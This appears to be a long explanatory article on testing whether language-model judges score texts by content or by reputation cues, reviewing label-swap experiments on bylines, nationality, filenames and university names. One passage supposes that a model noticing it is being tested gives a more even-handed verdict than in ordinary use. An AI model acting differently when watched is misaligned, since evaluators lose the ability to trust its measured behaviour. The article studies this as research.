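# Content-based versus reputation-based judgement in language models and how to test it

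## What it means to judge a text by its content or by its reputation

A judgement about a text can rest on the text itself or on what the judge already believes about its origin. Suppose two readers score the same essay. One reads it through, finds the argument sound and the prose a little slack, and gives it 7 out of 10. The other sees the author's name, remembers that this author usually writes well, skims a paragraph and also gives it 7. Nobody can tell from the scores alone which reader relied on the author's reputation. Finding out requires changing the name or the essay and checking whether each reader's score changes.

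*Content* means the words of the text being judged, excluding any information about who wrote or published it. *Reputation* means what others say or believe about a person, work or outlet. A *reputation cue* is anything shown to the judge that can evoke a reputation, such as a name, an affiliation, a label, a web address or a recognisable style.

The same ambiguity arises when the judge is a machine. A language model is a computer program that predicts what comes next in a text. Its developers train it on a large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, the model's *weights*, to improve its predictions. An *LLM judge* is a language model that someone uses to score, rank or classify texts. The user supplies the text with an instruction such as "rate the writing from 0 to 10", and the model returns a number. According to *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026), leading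 economics journals adopted a related tool, the automated refereeing service Refine.ink, in 2026 as a step in evaluating manuscripts before publication.

Language models pick up reputations from their training text. That text contains reviews, prize announcements, quarrels and obituaries, and a name that often appears near certain words comes to predict them. OpenAI acknowledged in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that its models may have learned about celebrities and public figures, because the training data may include public personal information. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) uses such associations to guess a person's nationality from a name. Its method has a model recall famous people with that name, then takes a vote over their nationalities. A model may struggle to explain the origin of the ending "-ovich" but still easily recall well-known people called Ivan Petrovich.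 Even an obscure author's name may therefore carry associations from well-known people who share it.

### How a reputation gets to the judge

A reputation can reach an LLM judge in three ways: the prompt states it, a web search returns it, or the model recalls it from training after recognising a name or a style. These can combine. For example, a bare name in the prompt has little effect unless the model learned associations with it in training.

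Cues can appear in parts of the prompt where a tester would not look for them. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) points out that names reach deployed assistants through user profiles, stored memory, résumés and email signatures. Popov tested filenames by presenting four of his own short texts, none of which had ever been online, under six filenames each, including "Document.md", "Document_from_Chen.md" and "Document_from_Claude.md". Three current models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) rated the writing from 0 to 10, and each model rated every pairing of text and filename 152 times. The filename typically changed the rating by 0.1 or 0.2 points, which is small, although the models used less than half of the scale.

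A judge with a search tool can look up a text's title and find reviews, citation counts or the author's home page, so removing the author's name from a manuscript may not hide who wrote it. A tester can prevent this by switching search off or by using text that nobody has posted online.

Recall from training is harder to prevent, because it doesn't require a byline. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave an open model, Qwen2.5-72B, the title and abstract of a paper and five candidate authors who worked on related topics. The model ranked the true author first in 42 percent of cases, about twice the 20 percent expected from random guessing. Twenty graduate researchers managed 11 percent, but chance is a better baseline than this figure, which is oddly low and rests on only five papers per person. The papers appeared after the model's training,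 so it could not simply have memorised the bylines. It seems to have matched the subject and framing of each abstract to what it had learned about the candidates, and it did much better when the wrong candidates came from unrelated fields. Identifying an author without a shortlist is harder, but deleting the name still does not guarantee a *blind condition*, the run of a test in which the judge does not learn the source.

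### Two effects, measured separately

Write S(t, c) for the average score that a judge gives to text t when the input carries reputation cue c. The average runs over repeated trials, because a model can return different numbers for the same input. Two differences then matter:

Reputation effect = average over texts t of [ S(t, c₁) − S(t, c₀) ]

Content effect = average over cues c of [ S(t₁, c) − S(t₀, c) ]

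The *reputation effect* is the average change in the judgement when someone changes the cue, say from an unknown name (c₀) to a famous one (c₁), and keeps the text the same. The *content effect* is the average change when someone replaces a weaker text (t₀) with a better one (t₁) and keeps the cue the same. Both are causal quantities because they measure the result of an intervention. A correlation between fame and high scores would not be enough to show a reputation effect, since famous authors may also write better essays.

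The two effects do not trade off. In the invented scores below, four judges each rate a strong and a weak essay under both a famous and an unknown name.

| Judge | Strong, famous | Strong, unknown | Weak, famous | Weak, unknown | Reputation effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the text only | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Responds to the name only | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
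| Responds to both | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Responds to neither | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the reason for measuring both. A judge that gives every text a 6 gets a perfect result on any test for name bias, even though its scores don't depend on the content.

Popov's data show a judge of the "both" type. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, changing the filename moved the average score of a single text by as much as 0.85 points, while the gap between its highest-rated and lowest-rated texts was 1.9 points. That gap is only a rough measure of the content effect, because the four texts differ in genre and length as well as in quality. Gemini 4 Argon scored texts labelled "Chen" only about 0.05 points below texts labelled "Sergey" on average, because larger effects in opposite directions largely cancelled. The "Chen" label raised the score of an economics exam answer by 0.24 points and lowered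 the score of an extract from a popular book by 0.35. An average near zero is therefore hard to interpret without the difference for each text.

To isolate the effect of reputation, a test has to keep the text the same. In *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test*, van Cranenburgh and Koolen (2020) asked 48 readers how literary they found eight anonymised 250-word fragments of Dutch novels, and compared the answers with a large survey in which people had rated whole novels by author and title. A thriller ranked 156th of 401 novels in the survey came third of the eight fragments, and a literary novel ranked seventh in the survey came sixth. The blind readers weren't given names, but they also had only one passage to judge, while the survey respondents were remembering a complete book, including its plot. As van Cranenburgh and Koolen acknowledge, two things changed at once, so the comparison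 cannot show how much each contributed.

### When reputation is good evidence

A reputation effect is not automatically a mistake. Suppose that careful readers have scored an author's earlier essays and the average is 8. That record serves as a *prior*, an estimate made before reading. The judge now reads the new essay, and it looks like a 6. Both figures are uncertain, since good authors have bad days and readers misjudge. If the uncertainty on each side follows a bell curve, Bayes' rule (the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence) gives a weighted average. Each figure counts in proportion to its *precision*, p, which is one divided by its variance:

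Estimate = (p of record × 8 + p of reading × 6) ÷ (p of record + p of reading)

When the record and the reading are equally precise, the estimate is (8 + 6) ÷ 2 = 7. When the reading is four times as precise as the record, the estimate is (1 × 8 + 4 × 6) ÷ 5 = 6.4. If the reading had no error, the estimate would be 6 and the record would have no effect.

If the same essay carried the name of an author whose record averages 4, the estimate would fall from 7 to 5 in the equal case and from 6.4 to 5.6 in the other. A perfectly rational judge would therefore show a reputation effect of 2 points or 0.8 points, depending on how far it can trust its own reading.

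Heesen (2017), in *When journal editors play favorites*, applied this arithmetic to a journal editor who cares only about quality. She knows the average standard of some authors' work but not of others', receives an unbiased but noisy referee's report on each paper, and accepts those she estimates to be above a fixed bar. If the bar lies above the average paper, she accepts papers by known authors more often than papers by unknown ones, even though the two groups are equally good. This happens because her estimates for unknown authors stay close to the field's average, whereas her estimates for known authors spread out more widely, so more of them clear a high bar. In a simple version given in *On Equitable Non-Anonymous Review*, a reply to Heesen, every source of variation has the same size, and the editor accepts 5.1 percent of papers by known authors and 4.2 percent of papers by unknown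 ones. Readers gain from this, because the accepted papers by known authors are also better on average.

How much a reader gains from knowing who wrote a text depends on the field. In laboratory science, the reader has to take the author's word that the experiment happened as described, and the author's record helps the reader decide whether to. A mathematical paper contains the whole contribution, and a competent reader can check every step of the proof, so Heesen argues that the author's name adds nothing. Similarly, the name should matter little for an essay that sets out its entire argument, provided that the judge can follow it, but a good deal for one that relies on private interviews or unpublished figures.

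Whether a judge should use reputation also depends on what the user asked for. "Is this source reliable?" is a question about a track record, and a judge that ignored the record would answer it badly. "Score this essay on its merits" rules the record out, even where it would improve the guess. Science has a similar, long-standing norm that the same impersonal criteria apply to a claim whoever makes it, which *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* traces to the sociologist Robert Merton. Leaving the record out also keeps an editor who already knows it from counting it twice. Suppose a judge gives a score of 7 that already reflects the author's record, but the editor believes it is based on the text alone. She will average it with the 8 she has in mind from the record and arrive at 7.5, when the right answer was 7.

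Fairness is separate from accuracy. Heesen grants that readers benefit from the editor's knowledge of authors, but he holds that she wrongs a good author when she rejects a paper she would have accepted had she known the author's work. He proposes hiding names from editors as well as referees. The reply instead proposes sending unknown authors' papers to two referees and known authors' papers to one, to even out the evidence. In the simple version of this scheme, both groups have an acceptance rate of 4.2 percent, and the editor discards no information. But the scheme needs an editor whose beliefs about authors are unbiased, and the reply concedes that few real editors come close.

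### What a famous name does to human referees

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) provides an unusually clean measurement of the reputation effect in people. Two of the researchers, Vernon L. Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written a finance paper together. Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career research associate with 42. They worked at the same institute, so the name could change while the affiliation stayed the same. A finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to referee the paper and showed them Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. The team kept the paper off the internet until the data were in, so referees couldn't find out who wrote it by searching.

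The journal received 534 reports. Fame affected who agreed to review. Of those who replied, 38.5 percent accepted when the invitation named Smith, 30.7 percent when it named no one, and 28.5 percent when it named Inoua. To keep this self-selection from affecting the verdicts, the main comparison uses only the 313 referees whose invitation named no one and who saw a name, if at all, only on the manuscript.

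| Name on the manuscript | Reports | "Reject" | "Minor revision" or "accept" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua (novice) | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith (laureate) | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Replacing the name of the novice, Inoua, with that of the laureate, Smith, cut recommendations to reject by almost 43 percentage points. Compared with the blind condition, which showed no name, Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by about 26 points and Inoua's raised it by about 17, so the novice was penalized as well as lacking the laureate's advantage.

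These referees may have been reasoning partly like Heesen's editor, since a laureate's record is some evidence about a paper whose calculations a referee has no time to repeat. But the referees also answered six questions about the manuscript, and their answers to all six were more favourable under Smith's name, including whether the organisation was appropriate and whether the figures and tables were. A referee can judge these directly from the manuscript, so the author's record should count for little. Huber and colleagues compare the pattern to the halo effect, the tendency of a good first impression to colour ratings of everything else. For these items, that explanation fits better than Bayesian reasoning.

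Every referee saw the same manuscript, so the experiment cannot compare the effect of reputation with the effect of content. It also cannot show whether the referees would have noticed a weaker version, or which group judged the paper correctly.

The 43-point difference in Huber and colleagues' experiment does not carry over to every cue. It comes from an extreme contrast, a Nobel laureate against a beginner, and a milder cue may move human judges very little. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) had 4,147 scientists in six disciplines rate abstracts whose stated university or country varied. They estimated that any plausible average difference lay between −0.26 and 0.28 points on a scale from 4 to 20. However, their raters read only an abstract, saw an affiliation rather than a famous name, and knew that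 their scores had no consequences. By contrast, *The present and future of peer review* describes a real computing conference at which reviewers who could see names and affiliations were more likely than blind reviewers to favour famous authors, top universities and top companies.

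## One statement, many stated authors: the label-swap experiments

The experiment with Smith's and Inoua's names was a *label swap*, a test that keeps the text fixed and changes only its stated source. Language models suit this kind of test well because a single model normally starts each conversation with no memory of the last, and can therefore judge the same text under every label. The journal needed hundreds of referees because a person who has read a manuscript under one name cannot read it afresh under another.

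### Statements by "a person from China"

In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (*Science Advances*, November 2025), Germani and Spitale used a label swap on political and public health topics. The detailed figures come from a May 2025 preprint, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*.

Four models wrote the texts: OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, DeepSeek Reasoner from China and Mistral Large from France. The prompt was to write one concise paragraph on the right position to hold on a topic. The 24 topics included vaccination mandates, healthcare systems, media freedom and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model wrote 50 statements per topic, for a total of 4,800.

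The same four models then rated their agreement with every statement from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement) and briefly explained each rating. Each model rated each statement under ten versions of the prompt. One version gave no source. The other nine attributed the statement to "a person", a person from China, France or the US, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models, identified by name and country. Every human label was false, because no human had written any of the statements. With 4,800 statements, this came to 192,000 ratings.

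"Agreement" here means the rating a model gave a statement, not how closely two raters' scores matched. In the blind condition, average agreement was above 90 out of 100 for every pairing of writer and rater, and usually around 95. Germani and Spitale conclude that talk of national ideologies in AI models is premature. A narrower reading is that each model wrote moderate positions that the others could endorse. The models endorsed each other's statements about Taiwan less readily. When the statements were unlabelled, DeepSeek gave its own an average of 92 and Grok's 56.

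All four models gave statements lower ratings on average when they were attributed to "a person from China". DeepSeek's average rating fell the most, by 6.2 points out of 100 across all topics. About half of that drop came from statements about politics and international relations, which made up only an eighth of the total.

| Rater | "A person from China", politics and international relations | "An LLM", all topics |
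|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 | −0.5 |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 | −0.3 |
| Mistral Large | −4.5 (not significant) | −0.9 |
| o3-mini | −2.6 | +0.6 |

The figures are changes from the blind condition, in points out of 100. Mistral's drop is larger than o3-mini's but not statistically significant. The test compares the ranks of the ratings, so a few ratings near zero may have pulled Mistral's average down without affecting the ranks much.

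The politics group covers Taiwan, the war in Ukraine and the war in Gaza. The Chinese label lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 23.2 points on Ukraine and raised it by 1.2 on Gaza, which implies a fall of roughly 50 points on Taiwan if the three topics count equally. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a press release about the study, gives 75 percent as the maximum drop on such topics.

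Individual ratings changed even more. DeepSeek gave 0.85 to a statement supporting Taiwan's independence when the author was "a person" and 0 when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation for the first rating discussed the argument's coherence. Its explanation for the second was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Similarly, Grok 2 gave a statement in favour of universal, publicly funded healthcare 0.95 when it came from "a person" and 0 when it came from "a person from the USA", because the proposal did not match the American system.

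Germani and Spitale call the main result an anti-Chinese bias, but they suggest a more specific explanation, that the model expects people to share their government's position and judges the statement from that point of view. Its rating would then reflect how well the statement fits the stated author rather than how much the model agrees with it. General hostility to Chinese authors would not explain why the label made no visible difference on environmental topics or slightly raised agreement on Gaza. A direct test would attach the Chinese label to statements that defend Beijing's position on Taiwan. General hostility would lower the ratings of these statements too, whereas a reaction to a mismatch between author and opinion would not. The 4,800 statements are poorly suited to this test because even DeepSeek's own statements departed from Chinese policy on Taiwan.

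### Human or machine

In that experiment, attributing a statement to a language model changed the average rating by less than one point. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, found a much larger effect when they showed two texts side by side, one labelled as human-written and the other as AI-written.

Their human texts came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of these in Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a Cockney version and a science fiction version. They gave GPT-4 the plainest retelling and asked it to rewrite the story in each of the 30 styles. The judges, 556 people and 13 language models, saw both versions and chose the one that better matched the style. Some saw no authorship labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels reversed.

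| Judges | GPT-4's version chosen, no labels | Correct labels | Reversed labels | Reversed minus correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

The label effect was 2.5 times as large in the models as in the people, a figure unchanged in the paper's latest version, of 9 September 2026. All 13 models had a larger effect than the human average. Leaving out the most extreme model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, changes the ratio only slightly, to 2.4, and leaving out any single style gives between 2.3 and 2.7.

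The 34-point effect cannot be compared directly with the half-point effects in Germani and Spitale's data, because the first comes from choices between two passages and the second from ratings. When two passages seem about equally good, a slight preference for one label can decide the choice, while the same preference might barely move a rating. Reversing the labels also changes both passages' labels at once, so the result combines any penalty for the AI label with any bonus for the human label.

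The original labels also mixed fame with humanity. One read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and the other "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so judges might have preferred the first because Queneau is famous rather than because he is human. Haverals and Martin reran the test on the models with two other pairs of labels, "written by a human" against "written by an award-winning AI" and "Human-authored" against "AI-authored". Both produced a similar effect, so the models' preference does not depend on Queneau's name. They did not repeat this check with human judges, so the human figure of 13.7 points, and therefore the ratio of 2.5, still depends on the original labels.

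The effect also wasn't limited to GPT-4's writing. In a second study, 14 models each wrote all 30 styles and judged one another's versions against Queneau's. Reversing the labels raised the share of choices favoring the AI version by 25.8 percentage points. The same model judged the same pair under both correct and reversed labels in 5,846 cases, and it changed its choice in about a third of them.

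One exercise is a lipogram, a text that must avoid a chosen letter, in this case "e", so anyone can check whether it follows the rule. Wright's version never uses the letter, while GPT-4's uses it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 trials under correct labels, but in 23 of 36 when the label said that a human had written it. One model praised it for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'". People chose it less often when it was labelled as human, in 6 of 33 cases compared with 12 of 31 under correct labels. These are small numbers, but the models' choices show a label outweighing a plain fault in the text.

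The models' explanations changed along with their choices. In the Cockney exercise, the models praised Wright's heavy phonetic spelling under correct labels, but one called it "nearly incomprehensible" when the label attributed it to an AI. The models wrote these explanations after choosing, so the explanations may only justify choices already made.

### A name in a filename

In both experiments, the model was told outright who had written the text. In Popov's study, the only cue was the filename, which changed the 0-to-10 scores slightly, up or down depending on the judge. On the four human-written texts, a filename containing "ChatGPT", "Claude" or "Gemini" lowered the average score by 0.09 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 for Gemini 4 Argon, but raised it by 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with a neutral filename or one containing "Sergey".

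Popov had also predicted that each judge would favour its own name over its rivals' names. Only Gemini did so on average, by just 0.05 points. The effect of Claude's own name on its scores varied widely between texts. When the filename contained "Claude" rather than a rival's name, Claude scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher but an extract from a popular book 0.56 points lower.

Four texts are too few to show whether such swings would appear in other texts. For a second study, Popov had the three companies' models write 90 texts on harmless subjects such as coffee, chess and road trips. Each judge scored every text 12 times under each of eight filenames. This time all three judges gave lower scores when the filename contained an AI name than when it contained a human name, by 0.11 to 0.13 points. This reversed the Claude result from the first study, although the comparisons differ slightly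 because the first study's baseline included the neutral filename and a human wrote its texts.

Popov then split the variation due to filenames into a label's average effect across all texts and the part that changes from text to text. The average effect accounted for about 63 percent of the variation for GPT and Gemini but only 18 percent for Claude. Subtracting Claude's average response to a name from every score would therefore leave most of the distortion in place.

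How the text reaches the model can matter as much as the label. The service that Popov used to run the models dropped the names of uploaded files, so he put the filename in the prompt. He also tried other methods with one judge, Claude, and one text, the exam answer. Under the original method, putting "Claude" in the filename raised the average score from 3.56 to 4.25. When a different Claude set-up received the text in the same form, the averages were 5.57 and 5.58. With real uploaded files, the label lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. This was a small exploratory check, but it suggests that a result from one interface may not hold in another.

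### Separating the parts of a cue

A label such as "according to six experts" combines several cues, implying that somebody holds the view, that several people do, and that they have standing. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, separated the elements of a similar label by adding them one at a time.

In their experiment, a model answered a factual question, saw some suggested answers and then answered again. In the simplest version, the suggestions appeared as plain text with no source. In the second, the same text appeared six times. In the third, six named people presented the suggestions as their own views, and in the fourth, one of the six also had a title such as "team leader". The suggestions could be all correct, all wrong or evenly mixed. Other models then rated the revised answers for accuracy from 1 to 5 without seeing the suggestions. The questions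 came from the standard sets ARC-Challenge, MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA.

| Element added | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Attribution to named people | −0.15 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| A title for one of them | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

Attribution to named people lowered the ratings of the model's answers by 0.07 to 0.15 points, several times as much as repetition changed them. Adding a title lowered them slightly further. Attribution affected the model that wrote the answers, not the judges.

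This is probably because names made the writer more inclined to follow the suggestions, and wrong suggestions did more harm than correct ones did good. On TruthfulQA, an automatic classifier estimated the probability that each answer endorsed the wrong claim. The average rose from 14 to 33 percent when all six people were wrong, but fell only to 9 percent when all six were right.

Guerra and colleagues measured the judges' own response separately by showing them the six people's views alongside an unchanged answer. On TruthfulQA, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when the six people were right and lower ones when they were wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed. Because the direction varied, an average over these judges would hide most of the effect. The team did not separate the effects of repetition, attribution and authority,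 so how much each one influences a judge is still unknown.

The same stepwise design would work for a byline. A tester could compare no byline, "written by a person", an invented name, the invented name with a professorship, and a famous name to see what each added element changes. A single step can still change several things at once. Guerra and colleagues acknowledge this about their own experiment, where "attribution" covers the names, the first-person phrasing and the impression that several people are speaking.

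### Why the label moves the score

If only the label changes and the tester repeats each rating often enough to average out chance, the label must have caused any difference in scores. The swap does not show why the label had this effect, and we need to know that to decide whether anything has gone wrong.

The label may carry relevant information. Queneau's name is some evidence of skill, and a rational judge would rely on it most where its own reading is least reliable. This makes the lipogram result less strange. Language models are known to handle individual letters badly, and a model that cannot tell whether a text avoids "e" has more reason to rely on the label than a person who can look. "Human-authored" is still poor evidence of a missing letter, however. A tester could check this explanation by including a correct letter count in the prompt. If the label still changed the choice,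 a lack of better evidence could not be the reason.

A novelist reported the same problem when a single sentence about past rejections lowered a model's rating of a 450,000-word book. Some drop might be reasonable there, because rejections are weak evidence about quality and a book of that length is hard to assess. By contrast, Germani and Spitale asked the models whether they agreed with a position, and an author's nationality has no bearing on whether, for example, Taiwan ought to be independent.

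The prompt may also invite the model to use the label. Germani and Spitale's prompt asked the model to evaluate a text "written by" a particular source without saying what to do with that information. Since people usually mention a fact because they think it matters, a model could reasonably take this as a request to consider the source. Adding "ignore who wrote the text" would test this. If the label then had no effect, the model had probably misread the task, and a clearer instruction would fix the problem. Otherwise, the user would have to remove the label. Guerra and colleagues plan a similar test for peer responses.

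Some of the change may come from adding any words at all. Compared with the blind condition, o3-mini agreed slightly more with statements attributed to "a person" (0.67 points) and to "an LLM" (0.60 points). The two labels mean opposite things but had almost the same effect, so the blind condition alone is a poor baseline. A better design also includes an uninformative label. "A person" can be that label when testing "a person from China", and Popov added the filename ending "_v2" to his second study for the same purpose.

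Finally, the model may respond to signs that it is being tested. Haverals and Martin showed each person only one kind of labelling, so that nobody would notice the labels changing. A model cannot compare separate conversations, but a single prompt containing two versions of the same bus story, one marked "AI-authored" and the other "Human-authored", looks very much like a test of attitudes to AI writing. A model that noticed this might give an even-handed verdict that it would not give in ordinary use, or the verdict the researcher seemed to expect. The swap would then measure behaviour under test, which could be more or less biased than everyday behaviour. A cue that belongs in the input, such as a filename or an email signature, makes the purpose harder to guess.

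## Scientific papers with swapped authors and universities

Scientific papers are well suited to label swaps because journals have already roughly sorted them by quality. A tester can compare how much a new author or university name changes a model's score with the difference in scores between papers from strong and weak journals.

### Famous economists and elite universities

In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) swapped the authors and universities on 330 economics papers, three from each of 110 journals. RePEc, an online index of economics research, ranks 100 of these journals, and the other ten are open-access titles. The researchers told each of four models to act as a reviewer for one of the five most selective economics journals and recommend a decision from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is).

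Each model rated every paper in 27 versions. One was blind, ten had the name of a prominent economist (five men and five women), ten had a randomly generated name, and six had an affiliation, ranging from MIT and Harvard to Chulalongkorn University in Thailand. That makes 8,910 ratings per model.

| Difference in rating | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 27B | LLaMA 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
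| Prominent male economist | +0.39 | +0.03 | +0.40 | +0.23 |
| Prominent female economist | +0.29 | −0.04 | +0.35 | +0.18 |
| Random male name | +0.09 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Random female name | +0.10 | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Harvard | +0.24 | +0.08 | +0.12 | +0.18 |
| MIT | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Chulalongkorn University | +0.03 | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Journal ranked 76–100, against 1–25 | −0.47 | −0.61 | −0.58 | −0.27 |
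| Unranked journal, against 1–25 | −1.19 | −1.44 | −1.45 | −1.01 |

The rows for names and universities give the change from the blind version of the same paper. The two journal rows compare different papers.

For GPT-4o mini, a prominent man's name added 0.39 points. That is more than the 0.30-point gap between journals ranked 51 to 75 and the top 25, and a little less than the 0.47-point gap between the lowest-ranked group and the top 25. An MIT or Harvard affiliation added 0.08 to 0.24 points, depending on the model. These effects all look small compared with the gap of a point or more between the top journals and the unranked ones.

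Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly responded to famous names, but it rated the same paper 0.26 points higher when it was attributed to MIT rather than Chulalongkorn University. A test that swapped only names would have found almost no bias in the model.

GPT-4o mini responded partly to the presence of any name. Random names raised its ratings by about 0.1 points, a small but statistically significant increase, although Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe the difference between random names and the blind version as indistinguishable from zero. The advantage of a prominent man falls from 0.39 to 0.31 points when random male names are the baseline. The models also did not treat unknown authors as harshly as the human referees in Huber and colleagues' experiment, who rejected the novice's paper far more often than the anonymous one.

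Three of the models rated papers by prominent women below papers by prominent men. This may reflect fame rather than gender, since the five women may be less famous than the five men, and the same models did not rate papers with random female names below papers with random male names.

The gap between journals is only a rough measure of the content effect. Most economics journals let referees see who wrote a paper, so a journal's rank may partly reflect its authors' reputations. Averaging over a group of journals also hides the differences between good and bad papers within it. But the text does affect ratings, at least for Gemma. When Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave Gemma 1 percent of each paper, about 120 words on average, its ratings hardly varied with journal rank. When they gave it half the text or more, papers from higher-ranked journals clearly scored better.

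### Ten papers and four universities

*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested far fewer papers but repeated each test many more times. The researchers submitted ten recent articles from *PNAS*, a leading general science journal, to GPT-4o mini under 40 invented names. They paired each name with four real universities (Harvard, Stanford and a much less prominent public university in each one's state) and ran every combination 50 times.

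As an editor, the model scored the paper from 1 to 100 and decided whether to reject it without review. As a specialist reviewer, it scored the paper, wrote comments and decided whether to recommend rejection. The reviewer prompts also contained abstracts of recent *PNAS* articles to show the current standard in the field. The experiment used a separate prompt for each of the five tasks and produced 402,500 responses.

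With the real bylines removed, GPT-4o mini still correctly named who wrote six of the ten papers. It could do so because drafts and press coverage had circulated earlier, although *PNAS* published the papers after the model's training data ended. Howell and colleagues altered the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify who wrote the papers. The economics experiment used the same model, and economists often circulate drafts long before publication, so some of its "blind" ratings may have reflected the real author's reputation. That would tend to widen the gap between journals, since well-known authors appear more often in the top ones.

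Showing an author's identity lowered the rate at which the model reviewer recommended rejection by 1.7 percentage points, about 25 percent of the mean rate of 6.7 percent. This result is less certain than the size of the experiment suggests, because the blind condition had only 500 runs per prompt, compared with 80,000 runs with names. The model recommended rejection in 41 of the blind runs (8.2 percent). At the overall rate it would have done so in 33 or 34, so the finding depends on a difference of seven or eight verdicts.

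University prestige accounts for less than a third of the 1.7-point drop in the rejection rate. That drop applies to the regression's reference author, a white man at Harvard or Stanford. A less prominent university raises his rejection rate by only 0.5 points, so it is still about 1.2 points lower than an anonymous author's. The editor's quality scores rose by 1.3 percent when the reference author's identity appeared, and a less prominent university lowered them by 1.0 percent. Anonymous manuscripts may do worse because they look unfinished without an author.

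The comparison between universities is more reliable, because it has 40,000 runs on each side. Attributing a paper to a less prominent university lowered the editor's score by 1.0 percent and the reviewer's by 0.6 percent, or about one point at most on a 100-point scale. The drop in the editor's score appeared in all three broad fields and remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but the increase in rejections did not.

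By Heesen's reasoning, an affiliation should matter most in laboratory science, where readers have to take more on trust. But the editor's penalty was largest in the social sciences, at 1.7 percent, followed by biology at 1.1 percent and the physical sciences at 0.5 percent. Each field had only three or four papers, so a single unusual paper could produce this ordering.

Gender alone made almost no difference, but its effect depended on the university's prestige. Women's rejection rate relative to men's was 1.6 percentage points higher at the less prominent universities than at Harvard and Stanford. This difference remained significant after the correction, although the gender gap within each group of universities was not significant by itself.

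Howell and colleagues call the prestige penalty a bias because the manuscripts were identical, so the affiliation added no information about the work. But the model was given only one version at a time and could not compare them, so it had some reason to use the affiliation. A better objection is that the editor can also see the affiliation and may count it twice, once directly and once through the model's judgement.

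### What the synthetic CVs add

Howell and colleagues also tested how a model portrays academics from different universities. They had GPT-4.1 nano, another OpenAI model, write five CVs for each combination of name, university and field, 8,000 in total. Their regressions imply that the CVs for less prominent universities listed about 63 percent fewer publications and 74 percent fewer citations than those for Harvard and Stanford, and were much less likely to include tenure, a permanent academic post. In reality, tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions, so the CVs did not simply reflect real academic careers.

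The CVs support the explanation that the penalty arises because the model uses the university's name as a proxy for a track record it has imagined. But this evidence is indirect, and the CVs came from a different model than the one that reviewed the papers. The gender results are another reason for caution. In the CVs, 55 percent of men and 31 percent of women had tenure, yet a woman's name lowered the editor's score by only 0.2 percent and had no significant effect on the reviewer's. A model can therefore have a strong association and barely use it when judging a paper.

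A more direct test would state the same publication record next to both universities. If the penalty disappeared, the model had probably been guessing the record from the university. Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, supplied records by attaching invented CVs of strong or weak researchers to abstracts, and in another condition attached the names of famous authors. They report a systematic authorship bias when the models had this information.

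### No effect of identity, and little effect of content

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found no effect of affiliation. Two open models that can read figures as well as text, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, scored 165 submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference. The submission deadline fell after both models' training data ended. Each model scored every paper from 1 to 10 in a blind version, a version attributed to a highly ranked university and a version attributed to an invented university with a modest-sounding name.

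| Model | Blind | High-prestige | Low-prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 7.43 | 7.44 | 7.38 |
| Pixtral-Large | 7.11 | 7.13 | 7.08 |

Alharbi's other results show that the two models barely distinguished rejected papers from accepted ones, so these scores can't be explained by the models ignoring the author and concentrating on the paper. The conference's human reviewers gave an average of 3.4 to a group of clearly rejected papers and 6.8 to a group of clearly accepted ones. When the two models read the blinded text of the same papers, their average for every group fell between 7.0 and 7.2. Adding the figures raised Qwen's scores by 0.5 to 0.9 points, so the format of the submission affected its scores more than the paper's quality did.

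Alharbi also made content edits, which change the substance of the text but keep the stated source fixed, by planting 145 errors in 55 of the papers. Some errors changed a number in the abstract so that it contradicted the results. Others reversed a conclusion or misdescribed a figure. A reviewer could detect each error from evidence elsewhere in the paper.

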